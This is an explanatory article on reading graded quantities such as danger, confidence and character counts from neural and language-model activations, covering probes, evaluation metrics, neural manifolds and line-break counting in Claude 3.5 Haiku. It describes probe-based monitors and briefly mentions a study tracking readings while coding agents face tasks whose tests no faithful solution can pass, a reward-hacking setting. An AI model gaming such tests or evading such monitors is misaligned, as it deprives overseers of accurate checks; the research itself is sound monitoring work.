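# Reading continuous quantities such as confidence, time and risk from the activations of language models

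## What it means to read a quantity from neural activity or model activations

Brains and language models both hold graded quantities, such as how sure they are, how much time has passed or how dangerous a situation is, in the joint activity of many units. Reading a quantity means estimating its value from that activity, without relying on a person's or animal's report or a model's written answer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have just taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, twice the usual adult daily limit, and that they feel wonderful and would like some more. The chatbot's reply is imperfect evidence of how much danger the model represents, because the reply also depends on the model's instructions and its training in tone. An observer can instead compute a danger estimate from the model's activations and check whether it rises with the dose when nothing else in the message changes.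 *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) does this with three open models.

### Neurons, tokens and the residual stream

A neuron signals with short electrical pulses, and its firing rate is the number of pulses per second. Neuroscientists now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once and treat them as a population. *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically* represents the rate of one neuron as a point on a line, the rates of two neurons as a point in a plane, and the rates of *n* neurons as a point in a space with *n* axes. The point shifts as the animal looks around, moves or waits.

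A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers that revise these lists step by step. Each token position has its own running list, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

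$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one position. The two additions draw on different material. Attention reads from the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward part works only on the current position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so a 40-token message produces 1,280 of them.

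The position of the reading matters because attention gives the model access only to the current token and earlier ones. At the token for "8,000", the model has not yet processed "milligrams of Tylenol", so no probe could find an overdose there. Researchers therefore often take the reading at the last token before the reply, where the activations can reflect the whole message.

The activation is the counterpart of the population's firing rates. Neuroscientists record only a sample of the neurons, and each neuron responds a little differently every time, whereas anyone with a model's weights can read every number in the activation and rerun the same prompt as often as they like.

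### Encoding, decoding and the linear probe

An encoding model predicts activity from a quantity. For a single neuron, this gives a tuning curve, the neuron's average response as a function of the quantity. A decoding model estimates the quantity from activity. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* describes decoding as measuring what information the activity contains, and encoding as measuring how the activity represents that information.

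A decoded quantity can be a cause of the activity or an effect of it. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* points out that decoding speech from a listener's brain activity means working backwards from effect to cause, whereas a decoded arm movement is a result of the activity. Both cases occur in language models, since the dose in a message comes before the activation and the correctness of the answer comes after it.

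Neuroscientists call the fitted function a decoder; people who work on language models call it a probe. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\text{estimate} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. With an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and a constant of 0.1, the estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the estimate measures how far along that direction the activation lies. For a yes-or-no target, a logistic function converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses probes of this form to predict which option in a multiple-choice question is correct.

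The experimenter fits the probe's weights to training examples whose correct values are already known. The fitting procedure picks weights that make the errors on those examples small, usually with a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. A probe with 4,096 weights can normally fit 1,000 examples perfectly even with shuffled labels, so a good fit to the training examples proves little. The experimenter therefore tests the probe on held-out data, examples not used in the fitting.

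What the test can show depends on how the experimenter splits the data. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) probes for how relevant a document is to a search query, and it keeps all query-document pairs that share a query on the same side of the split. Otherwise a probe could do well by recognising queries. An experimenter who tries all 32 layers of a model on the test data and reports the best one has also used the test data for fitting. Careful studies therefore choose the layer on a separate validation set and run the final test once.

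*Decoding the Brain* uses the neuroscience term "decoder's dictum" for the idea that if information can be decoded from activity, this is strong evidence about what the activity represents. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this inference for language models. Published studies had used probes to recover the locations of places and the years in which historical figures died from a model's activations. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words it tends to appear with, and no network processes the name. These vectors still accounted for 42 to 59 percent of the variation. Activations from Llama-2-7B accounted for much more, at 87 percent for locations and 78 percent for years of death. But the advantage on years of death vanished when each person had a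 single static vector of their own, learned from Wikipedia.

A probe that performs well may therefore be detecting little more than which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz expects better evidence from tests that vary one quantity while keeping the wording almost constant, for example by changing the dose. But this also changes the numeral, so a probe that only responds to large numbers would pass. The test therefore needs a control in which the number increases without the danger increasing.

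### Curves and surfaces in activity space

As the dose increases smoothly from 500 to 20,000 milligrams, the activation traces a path. Such a path, or the surface that appears when two quantities vary, is called a manifold. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish two ways of counting its dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities needed to locate a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the whole shape. A flat ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle locates any point, and an embedding dimension of two. If the ring is bent out of its plane, its embedding dimension rises to three or more, but its intrinsic dimension is still one.

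In mice, the activity of the cells that track head direction lies on a ring so twisted that Jazayeri and Ostojic compare it to an elastic band. The ring's intrinsic dimension is one. Estimates of the embedding dimension depend on a convention, which is often to count the straight axes that capture 80 percent of the variance. Noise makes both kinds of dimension harder to estimate, and most methods tend to overestimate them.

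The shape matters because a linear probe projects activations onto a single direction. Projecting a ring onto any straight line sends different angles to the same point, so no set of weights can recover the angle. A gently bent arc is less of a problem because the projection keeps the points in order, though it may compress some parts of the scale and stretch others.

### Three targets that look alike

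The Tylenol message involves three quantities that an observer might want. The first is the number 8,000, which is in the text. The second is the danger, which the model has to infer and which depends on the substance, who took it and how quickly. The third is how likely the model's own answer is to be right.

The number stated in a message, the danger to the person who wrote it, and the model's confidence in judging that danger can vary separately. Someone who has walked 8,000 steps states the same number as someone who has taken 8,000 milligrams of a drug, but is in no danger. Someone who swallowed "the whole bottle" may be in danger without having stated a number. A model may be sure that 8,000 milligrams is an overdose and unsure about 3,500. But in a set of training messages where only the dose varies, the three quantities are correlated, because more milligrams mean more danger and,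 past a certain point, make an overdose easier to recognize. A direction that follows one of them will partly predict the others. Held-out accuracy cannot show which one the probe has found, because the held-out messages contain the same correlations.

Probes can predict how difficult a problem is for people much better than how difficult it is for a model. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that probes ranked competition problems by human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect order), but the correlation was only 0.58 for problems whose difficulty scores came from language models' attempts. The two sets contained different problems, which could explain the gap. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* by using the same competition questions for both targets. They took human difficulty from students'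 results and estimated each model's success rate by sampling several answers. Their probes used activations recorded before the model had written anything, and the rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate.

The gap widened with reasoning effort. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, the figure for human difficulty was nearly the same at low and high effort (0.84 and 0.83), while the figure for the model's own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The labels may explain some of that fall, because five sampled answers per question give a coarse success rate, and those rates differ little between questions when the model nearly always succeeds. Still, an observer who mistook the reading of human difficulty for a reading of the model's own success would predict failure on problems that are hard for students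 but that the model solves at high effort.

A probe meant to read a property of the situation may also be reading the wording of the text. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) trained probes on 22 open models to recover how well supported a medical claim is, on a four-level scale. The typical probe picked the right grade 47 percent of the time, where chance is 25 percent. When asked directly, the models that gave usable answers typically got 22 percent, so a model's stated answer is a poor guide to what a probe can recover. But most of the recovered signal was also available from the words of the claim, and the probes did not transfer to new topics or other grading schemes, so the reading is closer to the text than to a judgement about evidence. Strong support also does not make a claim true, since the collection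 includes 395 medical practices that once seemed well supported and that a randomised trial later overturned.

### Measuring how good a reading is

For a graded target, the strictest common measure is R squared, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a guesser who always gives the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the estimate and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. Perfect estimates score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, every probe for location scored below 0, including Llama-2's.

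Spearman correlation depends only on order. It replaces the values in each list with their ranks and correlates the ranks, so 1 means the same order, 0 means no monotone relation and −1 means the reverse order. It can differ greatly from R squared. If the true danger levels of four messages are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a probe returns 1, 2, 4 and 8, the Spearman correlation is 1 but R squared is −2.4.

Other measures suit yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain AUROC as how often a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

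Calibration is agreement between a stated probability and the observed frequency. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score depends on how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones, as well as on how well calibrated they are.

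In this example, five of ten answers are right. A score divides the answers into two groups of five, with four right answers in the first group and one in the second. The table compares three ways of assigning probabilities to the groups.

| Score | First group (4 of 5 right) | Second group (1 of 5 right) | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
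| Rescaled | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The overconfident score orders 16 of them correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong. Counting each tie as half, that makes (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. The score ranks answers well, but it gives 75 percent to answers that are right one time in five, and its Brier score is worse than that of a constant score of 50 percent. Rescaling its two values fixes its calibration without changing the ranking. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

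Sarfati and colleagues found the first problem in a model trained to forecast news events. The model's stated confidence and a probe on its activations ranked forecasts equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 each, but the stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093 compared with 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts to which the model gave 75 percent confidence came true 44 percent of the time.

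### Why a monitor might want a number

A monitor that outputs only "dangerous" or "safe" has a fixed alarm threshold. If it outputs a graded reading instead, the people who run it can choose the threshold afterwards and change it without retraining anything. Lowering the threshold catches more overdoses but raises more false alarms. Tayebi Arasteh tested a detector of weakly supported claims at several thresholds, each flagging a different share of the claims. Changing the threshold has limited benefit because the detector's AUROC was 0.69, which means it ranks the better supported claim as the weaker one in about three of every ten pairs. Lugoloobi and colleagues used predicted success to choose which of several models should answer each question, and on one set of mathematics problems this matched the best single model at up to 70 percent lower cost.

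Numerical readings can also be tracked over time. A danger reading that rises gradually from 0.1 to 0.4 over ten messages may never trigger an alarm set at 0.5, but the rise itself is a reason to look. The probe of Sarfati and colleagues gives an estimate at any point in the model's reasoning, before the model has committed to an answer. Scherbakov and colleagues followed readings turn by turn while coding agents worked on tasks whose tests no faithful solution could pass. Comparing readings over time assumes that 0.4 means the same at the end of a conversation as at the start.

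Doses of 5,000 and 50,000 milligrams both count as too much for one day, but they call for very different responses. A probe trained on yes-or-no labels also produces a number before anyone applies a threshold, but its training doesn't reward it for separating the two doses, and its logistic output may be close to 1 for both. Telling them apart reliably requires graded labels, which take more work to collect. For example, Lugoloobi and colleagues had to sample up to 50 answers per question to turn "solved" and "not solved" into a success rate.

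## Why one quantity traces a curve in a population of neurons

A head-direction cell fires fastest when the animal's head points in the cell's preferred heading, and more slowly the further the head turns from it. Its tuning curve therefore has a single hump. Other cells have similarly shaped humps centred on other headings, and together they cover the full circle.

Suppose a population has three such cells, which prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and each tuning curve is a Gaussian (a bell shape) with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. With the head at 0 degrees, the cells fire at 1.00, 0.14 and 0.14 of their maximum rates. At 60 degrees the rates are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.01, and at 120 degrees they are 0.14, 1.00 and 0.14. By 360 degrees they are back at their starting values, so the rates trace a closed loop when plotted in a space with one axis per cell.

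The path has to bend even when it doesn't form a closed loop. Along a straight line through activity space, each neuron's firing rate steadily rises, steadily falls or stays the same. If a neuron fires most in the middle of the range, its rate rises and then falls, so any population that contains such a neuron traces a curve. Some cells fire most at a particular moment after an event, so elapsed time traces a curve as heading does, but the ends of the curve for time don't meet.

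### How many straight axes the curve needs

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common tool for summarising such activity. It finds the straight axis along which the activity varies most, then the axis at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers usually estimate the embedding dimension by counting the axes needed to reach some share of the variance, here 95 percent. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, call this number the linear dimension. They proved that for two broad families of code it can be far larger than the number of quantities the neurons encode.

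In a translation-symmetric code, all neurons share one tuning shape and differ only in where it is centred, as with head-direction cells. In a multiplicative code, a neuron's firing rate is a product of separate factors. For example, attention may scale a visual neuron's response to a stimulus up or down.

We can find the linear dimension of a translation-symmetric code on a ring by splitting the population's activity into waves. The ring has length 1, so a tuning width σ of 0.05 corresponds to 18 degrees of heading, and the cells' preferred headings are evenly spaced. When the cells are ordered by preferred heading, their firing rates form a bump centred on the current heading. This bump is a sum of waves, where wave *k* fits *k* times round the ring. When the animal turns, the bump slides along the ring, and each wave shifts its phase but keeps its height. Wave *k* therefore moves the population's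 activity round a circle in its own plane, *k* times for each full turn of the head. The curve combines all these circles, and each circle adds two linear dimensions.

For a Gaussian bump, the height of wave *k* is proportional to $e^{-2\pi^2 k^2\sigma^2}$. The variance is proportional to the square of the height:

$$\text{variance at frequency } k \;\propto\; e^{-4\pi^2 k^2 \sigma^2}$$

With σ = 0.05 the exponent is −0.0987*k*², which gives these values once the average activity has been subtracted:

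| Frequency *k* | Relative variance | Axes used so far | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 | 2 | 39.0% |
| 2 | 0.674 | 4 | 68.1% |
| 3 | 0.411 | 6 | 85.8% |
| 4 | 0.206 | 8 | 94.7% |
| 5 | 0.085 | 10 | 98.3% |

Eight axes just miss 95 percent. The ninth takes the total to 96.5 percent, so the linear dimension is 9, or 10 if axes are counted in whole pairs. With σ = 0.01, which is 3.6 degrees, the variance falls off so slowly that it takes 44 axes. The animal's heading is still the only thing that varies. De and Chaudhuri replace the sum over frequencies with an integral, which gives a simple rule:

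$$L_{0.95} \approx \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{2}\,\pi\,\sigma} \approx \frac{0.44}{\sigma}$$

The rule returns 8.8 and 44.1 for the two widths, and it means that halving the tuning width doubles the linear dimension.

The result doesn't depend much on the 95 percent threshold. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no threshold, the participation ratio. It is the square of the sum of the variances along all the axes, divided by the sum of the squared variances. For the two rings it is 7.2 and 39.1.

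The reason for the growth is easiest to see when tuning is very narrow. If σ is 0.01 and 20 headings are spaced evenly round the ring, each heading activates its own small group of cells, with almost no overlap between groups, so all 20 points are about equally far apart. Two axes can hold at most three equidistant points, and 20 points need 19 axes.

Someone who treats the number of PCA components as the number of encoded quantities will wrongly conclude that the cells track dozens of quantities. The leading components may also show the curve's shape poorly. In the idealised ring, the first two trace a perfect circle, and the heading could be read from it. But when σ is 0.01, they hold only 7 percent of the variance and the next pair holds almost as much, so a little noise or unevenness among the cells is enough to mix the two pairs.

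More data won't solve the problem. De and Chaudhuri calculated the linear dimension without noise, and adding noise only raises it. Recording too few neurons hides the problem, because the linear dimension cannot exceed the number of neurons recorded. As more neurons are recorded, it rises and then levels off at its true value.

How much PCA overestimates the dimension of neural activity depends on the brain area. The overestimate is modest for head-direction cells because they are broadly tuned. It should be large for narrowly tuned cells. Cells in the primate visual cortex that serve the centre of gaze can respond to less than one degree of the visual field, and some of the rat's place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, cover under 1 percent of a large environment.

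The gap widens quickly when several quantities vary together. With translation-symmetric Gaussian tuning, linear dimension grows exponentially with the number of quantities. In De and Chaudhuri's example with eight quantities and broad tuning, capturing 95 percent of the variance takes more than 600,000 axes. In multiplicative codes, the linear dimensions of the factors roughly multiply. If tuning to a stimulus takes 9 axes and the effect of attention takes 2, the combination takes about 18. This growth also appeared in simulations in which every factor was a smooth S-shaped curve, so it doesn't require narrow humps.

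### Finding the shape without labels

The argument so far starts from known tuning curves. Topology can be used to look for the shape in the recorded activity itself, without data on which way the animal was facing. It studies the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching. Betti numbers count three of these features, in this order: separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A line has Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, a ring has 1, 1, 0, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, has 1, 2, 1. One of the torus's loops runs round the hole and the other runs round the tube, and the cavity is the inside of the tube.

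Recorded activity is a cloud of separate points, which has no loops. Persistent homology therefore places a ball round every point and grows the balls. Loops and cavities appear as the balls overlap and vanish as the balls fill them in. Small gaps between neighbouring points produce loops that close almost at once, while a real hole in the data persists over a wide range of ball sizes. A bar chart of these lifetimes, called a barcode, shows which features last.

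Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*, recorded head-direction cells in the thalamus and postsubiculum of mice. Cells that fired together while the mice were awake also fired together during sleep, in a packet of activity about 60 degrees wide. The thalamic recordings, from seven mice, contain the predicted ring. Their barcodes have one long-lived loop and no lasting cavity, and when a closed curve is fitted to the cloud of points, each point's position along the curve closely follows the measured heading. Equal turns of the head cover roughly equal distances along the ring, so matching position to heading requires only a choice of starting point and direction. Sessions with 9 to 50 neurons were enough to show this. In one session, position on the ring accounted for about 94 percent of the covariation between neurons, compared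 with about 75 percent for the measured heading. The ring therefore seems to follow the animal's own sense of direction more closely than the heading measured by camera does.

The ring also appears in REM sleep, when the animal isn't moving its head and gets no directional cues, so the brain must be able to generate it on its own. In non-REM sleep the points spread over a cone, where position around the cone still corresponds to heading. Distance from the tip follows the overall firing rate, which now rises and falls. A decoder built on the waking ring would miss this second quantity. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) reports a similar ring in the postsubiculum, where the angle around the ring again gave the animal's heading without labels.

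The joint activity of grid cells has a more complicated shape. Each cell fires at many places in an environment, and these places form a hexagonal pattern. Neighbouring cells whose patterns have the same spacing make up a module. Because the patterns repeat, the module's activity returns to its earlier state when an animal walks far enough in either of two independent directions. Each direction therefore gives a loop, and the two loops together make a torus.

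Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this with 7,671 cells from three rats. They found six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each, leaving out cells that also responded to head direction. For each module, they reduced the activity to six principal components and computed the barcode. An ideal hexagonal pattern would also need six, because it is the sum of three waves and each wave takes two. While the rats foraged in an open box, all six modules showed the four long bars of a torus: one for a single piece, two for loops and one for a cavity. Each of these bars was longer than every bar from 1,000 control datasets made by randomly shifting the cells' spike times.

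The torus also appeared in five of the six modules in REM sleep and in four in slow-wave sleep. One module with 72 usable cells showed it in neither state, perhaps because it had too few cells. Another showed it in slow-wave sleep only when Gardner and colleagues restricted the analysis to 69 cells that fire in bursts. Researchers can therefore fail to find a shape because of which cells they sampled, as well as because the neural code lacks it.

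The torus doesn't simply reflect the animal's behaviour. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports it in mice whose heads were fixed and who could only run forwards or backwards on a wheel. Its cause is less settled. Gardner and colleagues attributed it to connections within the grid-cell network because it persists in sleep, but di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic brain activity also plays a key part in its appearance.

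Counting holes helps only with shapes that have them. A bent arc has no holes, so it has the same Betti numbers as a straight line or a solid ball. Most graded quantities, such as the dose of a drug, run from low to high without looping back, so a barcode cannot show whether their curve is straight or bent.

### Codes that rise with the quantity

Some neurons have no preferred value and fire faster as the quantity increases. If every neuron's rate rises or falls in proportion to the quantity, the population's activity moves along a straight line, and all the variance lies along one axis. *Generative AI as a transformational logic for cognitive neuroscience* (2026) contrasts the ring-shaped networks that hold a heading with networks that can settle at any point along a line. The latter suit graded quantities such as eye position.

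Motor units, each of which is a spinal motor neuron and the muscle fibres it drives, come close to this. Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) recorded 134 of them while a monkey pushed on a fixed handle with varying force, in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*. When a unit was active, its firing rate correlated with force at 0.79 on average. The first principal component across all units correlated with force at 0.85, and four components accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

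The path can curve even when every neuron's rate rises with the quantity. Suppose each neuron switches from silent to fully active at its own threshold, with thresholds spread evenly over the range. The neurons then switch one after another, and each switch moves the population along a new axis. The first principal component holds 61 percent of the variance, and it takes 12 components to reach 95 percent. The path is nearly straight only when most neurons change gradually over the whole range.

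Even in this extreme case, the values stay in order along the first component, so a linear readout can still rank them. It can also rank values on a gently bent arc, but not on a ring.

### The case for flat descriptions in motor cortex

Research on the motor cortex has relied heavily, and with good reason, on flat descriptions of neural activity. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) point out that human motor areas contain tens of millions of neurons but control at most hundreds of muscles. Many neurons must therefore vary together, which leaves far fewer independent patterns than neurons. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) explains that if a few patterns capture most of the variance, researchers can treat the activity as lying on a flat surface, or hyperplane.

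Measurements have often supported this view. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025) reports that within single tasks, an average of two to four components accounted for 90 percent of the variance. When all tasks were pooled, the average was about five in the primary motor cortex and eight in the dorsal premotor cortex. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) argued that different movements reuse largely the same flat surface. The approach has also explained how an animal can prepare a movement without making it, even though the same neurons are active in both phases. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* credits Matthew Kaufman and colleagues with showing in 2014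 that preparation and execution can occupy separate dimensions of the same population's activity.

The experiments themselves may have kept the measured linear dimension low. An animal that repeats a few simple movements produces only a small part of its possible neural activity, and a short piece of a curve looks nearly straight. De and Chaudhuri offer this as one explanation of why PCA has worked so well, and suggest testing it by adding task parameters and checking whether the linear dimension rises steeply. Their other explanation is that brain areas differ. Their results apply most naturally to sensory areas and the hippocampus, whereas activity in motor cortex may lie on a flat surface because that makes it smoother and easier to control.

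Amematsro and colleagues challenge the flat picture more directly. Their monkeys only pushed forwards, but the required force changed over time in a dozen ways, from slow ramps to fast oscillations. Explaining 90 percent of the variance in motor cortex activity took more than 75 components, compared with four for the motor units. The researchers recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other, and they argue that about 100 neurons would have been too few to reveal this variety.

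Amematsro and colleagues attribute the large number of components to separate skills, such as correcting errors as they arise or playing out a learned pattern, each with its own region of activity space. The same force could occur with very different activity, depending on which skill the monkey was using. More than force was varying, so the activity may not be a single quantity tracing a strongly curved path. A large number of components is not enough to distinguish a curved code for one quantity from a code for many quantities.

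Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in a monkey turning a hand pedal (*An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*). Neural activity could differ greatly between moments when the pedal had nearly the same position and speed, but similar neural activity never went with very different movements. A decoder can therefore recover the movement if it can give the same answer for very different patterns of activity. The decoder they built on these findings outperformed every other interpretable method they compared it with, including methods that assume a flat surface.

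## Curved representations of quantities inside language models

The best-understood curved representation in a language model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of fixed width, so a model that predicts such text well has to predict where the lines end. It receives only tokens, with no character counts and no image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

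### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to 46 characters and fit. The right prediction depends on the current character count, the line width and the length of the next word.

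Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 recovered the number of characters since the last line break with an R squared of 0.985. But the average layer-2 activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting one-dimensional curve rather than a straight line, and capturing 95 percent of their variance takes six principal components.

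The researchers first noticed the curve through sparse features, which come from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and its weight in the sum is the feature's activity.

Gurnee and colleagues used a closely related method to find ten features whose activity varies smoothly with the character count. For example, one responds between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strength indicates where the count falls between them. Together the features cover the curve much as place cells cover an animal's environment, and those for higher counts respond to wider ranges. A reconstruction from these ten features alone stays close to the whole curve.

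The character count is built by attention heads, which are units in an attention layer that work in parallel, each drawing on earlier positions in its own way. The key heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, but the rays point in different directions, so their sum is curved. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R squared of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

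The model then has to compare the count with the line width, which is represented along a second curve in the activations at line-break tokens. An attention head computes a query from the current activation and a key from each earlier one, and it attends most to positions where the dot product of query and key is large. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the count curve relative to the width curve before taking this product.

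A simplified example shows why the rotation needs a curve. Suppose both quantities lie on a circle at 2 degrees per character, and the head turns the count forward by 16 degrees, or 8 characters. For count *i* and width *k*, the product is

$$\text{query} \cdot \text{key} = \cos\bigl(2^\circ \times (k - i - 8)\bigr)$$

The attention head's response peaks when 8 characters remain in the line, whether the character count is 42 in a 50-character line or 72 in an 80-character line. If the character count and line width both lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product doesn't track how many characters remain. It is 2,100 for 42 and 50, and 5,760 for 72 and 80. A count of 50 in an 80-character line gives 4,000, which falls between the two even though 30 characters remain.

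The peak on a single circle is broad, and the product is still 0.72 with 30 characters remaining. A second circle, at 6 degrees per character and turned by the same 8 characters, peaks in the same place but gives −0.67 with 30 characters remaining. Adding dimensions therefore makes the combined peak narrower.

Haiku also combines several boundary heads, usually about three, with different offsets. One of these heads produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the sum of the heads' outputs differs between the two cases.

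In its later layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces. In the sum of the two vectors, a flat boundary separates the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations predicted whether a line break came next with an AUROC of 0.91.

### What the interventions tested

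Gurnee and colleagues set the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace to zero at one early layer. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they also subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for other counts. Making this change in only the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Both tests gave similar results for the characters remaining, so the model uses both the character count and the characters remaining when it predicts line breaks.

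The evidence about individual heads is less direct. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes, into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break now also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of 180 two-character insertions had only a moderate effect, and the effect correlated with how much attention the insertion drew away from the previous line break. The evidence about the final decision is how well the flat boundary classifies real text. Gurnee and colleagues expect words of several tokens to require additional mechanisms.

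The researchers' first attempt, with linear regression probes and activation patching, made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width. The researchers then used sparse features to identify which quantities to look for.

### Partial replications in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing and geometric analysis on open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows the share of line breaks that each model predicted correctly and the best linear probe for the character count. For two models, the line-break score is a range across the model family.

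| Model | Correct line breaks | Best R squared | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 0.363 | 6 |

GPT-2 breaks lines poorly, and a probe can't read the count well from its activations. In the other models, a good probe doesn't always accompany good line breaking. The count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, although the smaller model gets far fewer breaks right. The Gemma-3 models break lines well, but the probe on Gemma-3-4B does poorly. In every model except GPT-2, the average activations trace a smooth curve, and three components account for at least 94 percent of its variance.

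Every line had the same width, so the characters used and the characters remaining always added up to about 150, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In Llama-3.1-8B the curve turns by 1.94 degrees per character, or about one full turn per line, so it may track the fraction of the line used. T-Tech ran no interventions, so the replication covers the shape of the representation but not whether the model uses it. Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* offers some evidence that the curve matters for the task. When a small transformer learned to predict line breaks, the counting curve appeared abruptly, at the same time as accurate predictions.

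In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for such curves in other tasks, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text. For each quantity, they averaged the activations at every value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance.

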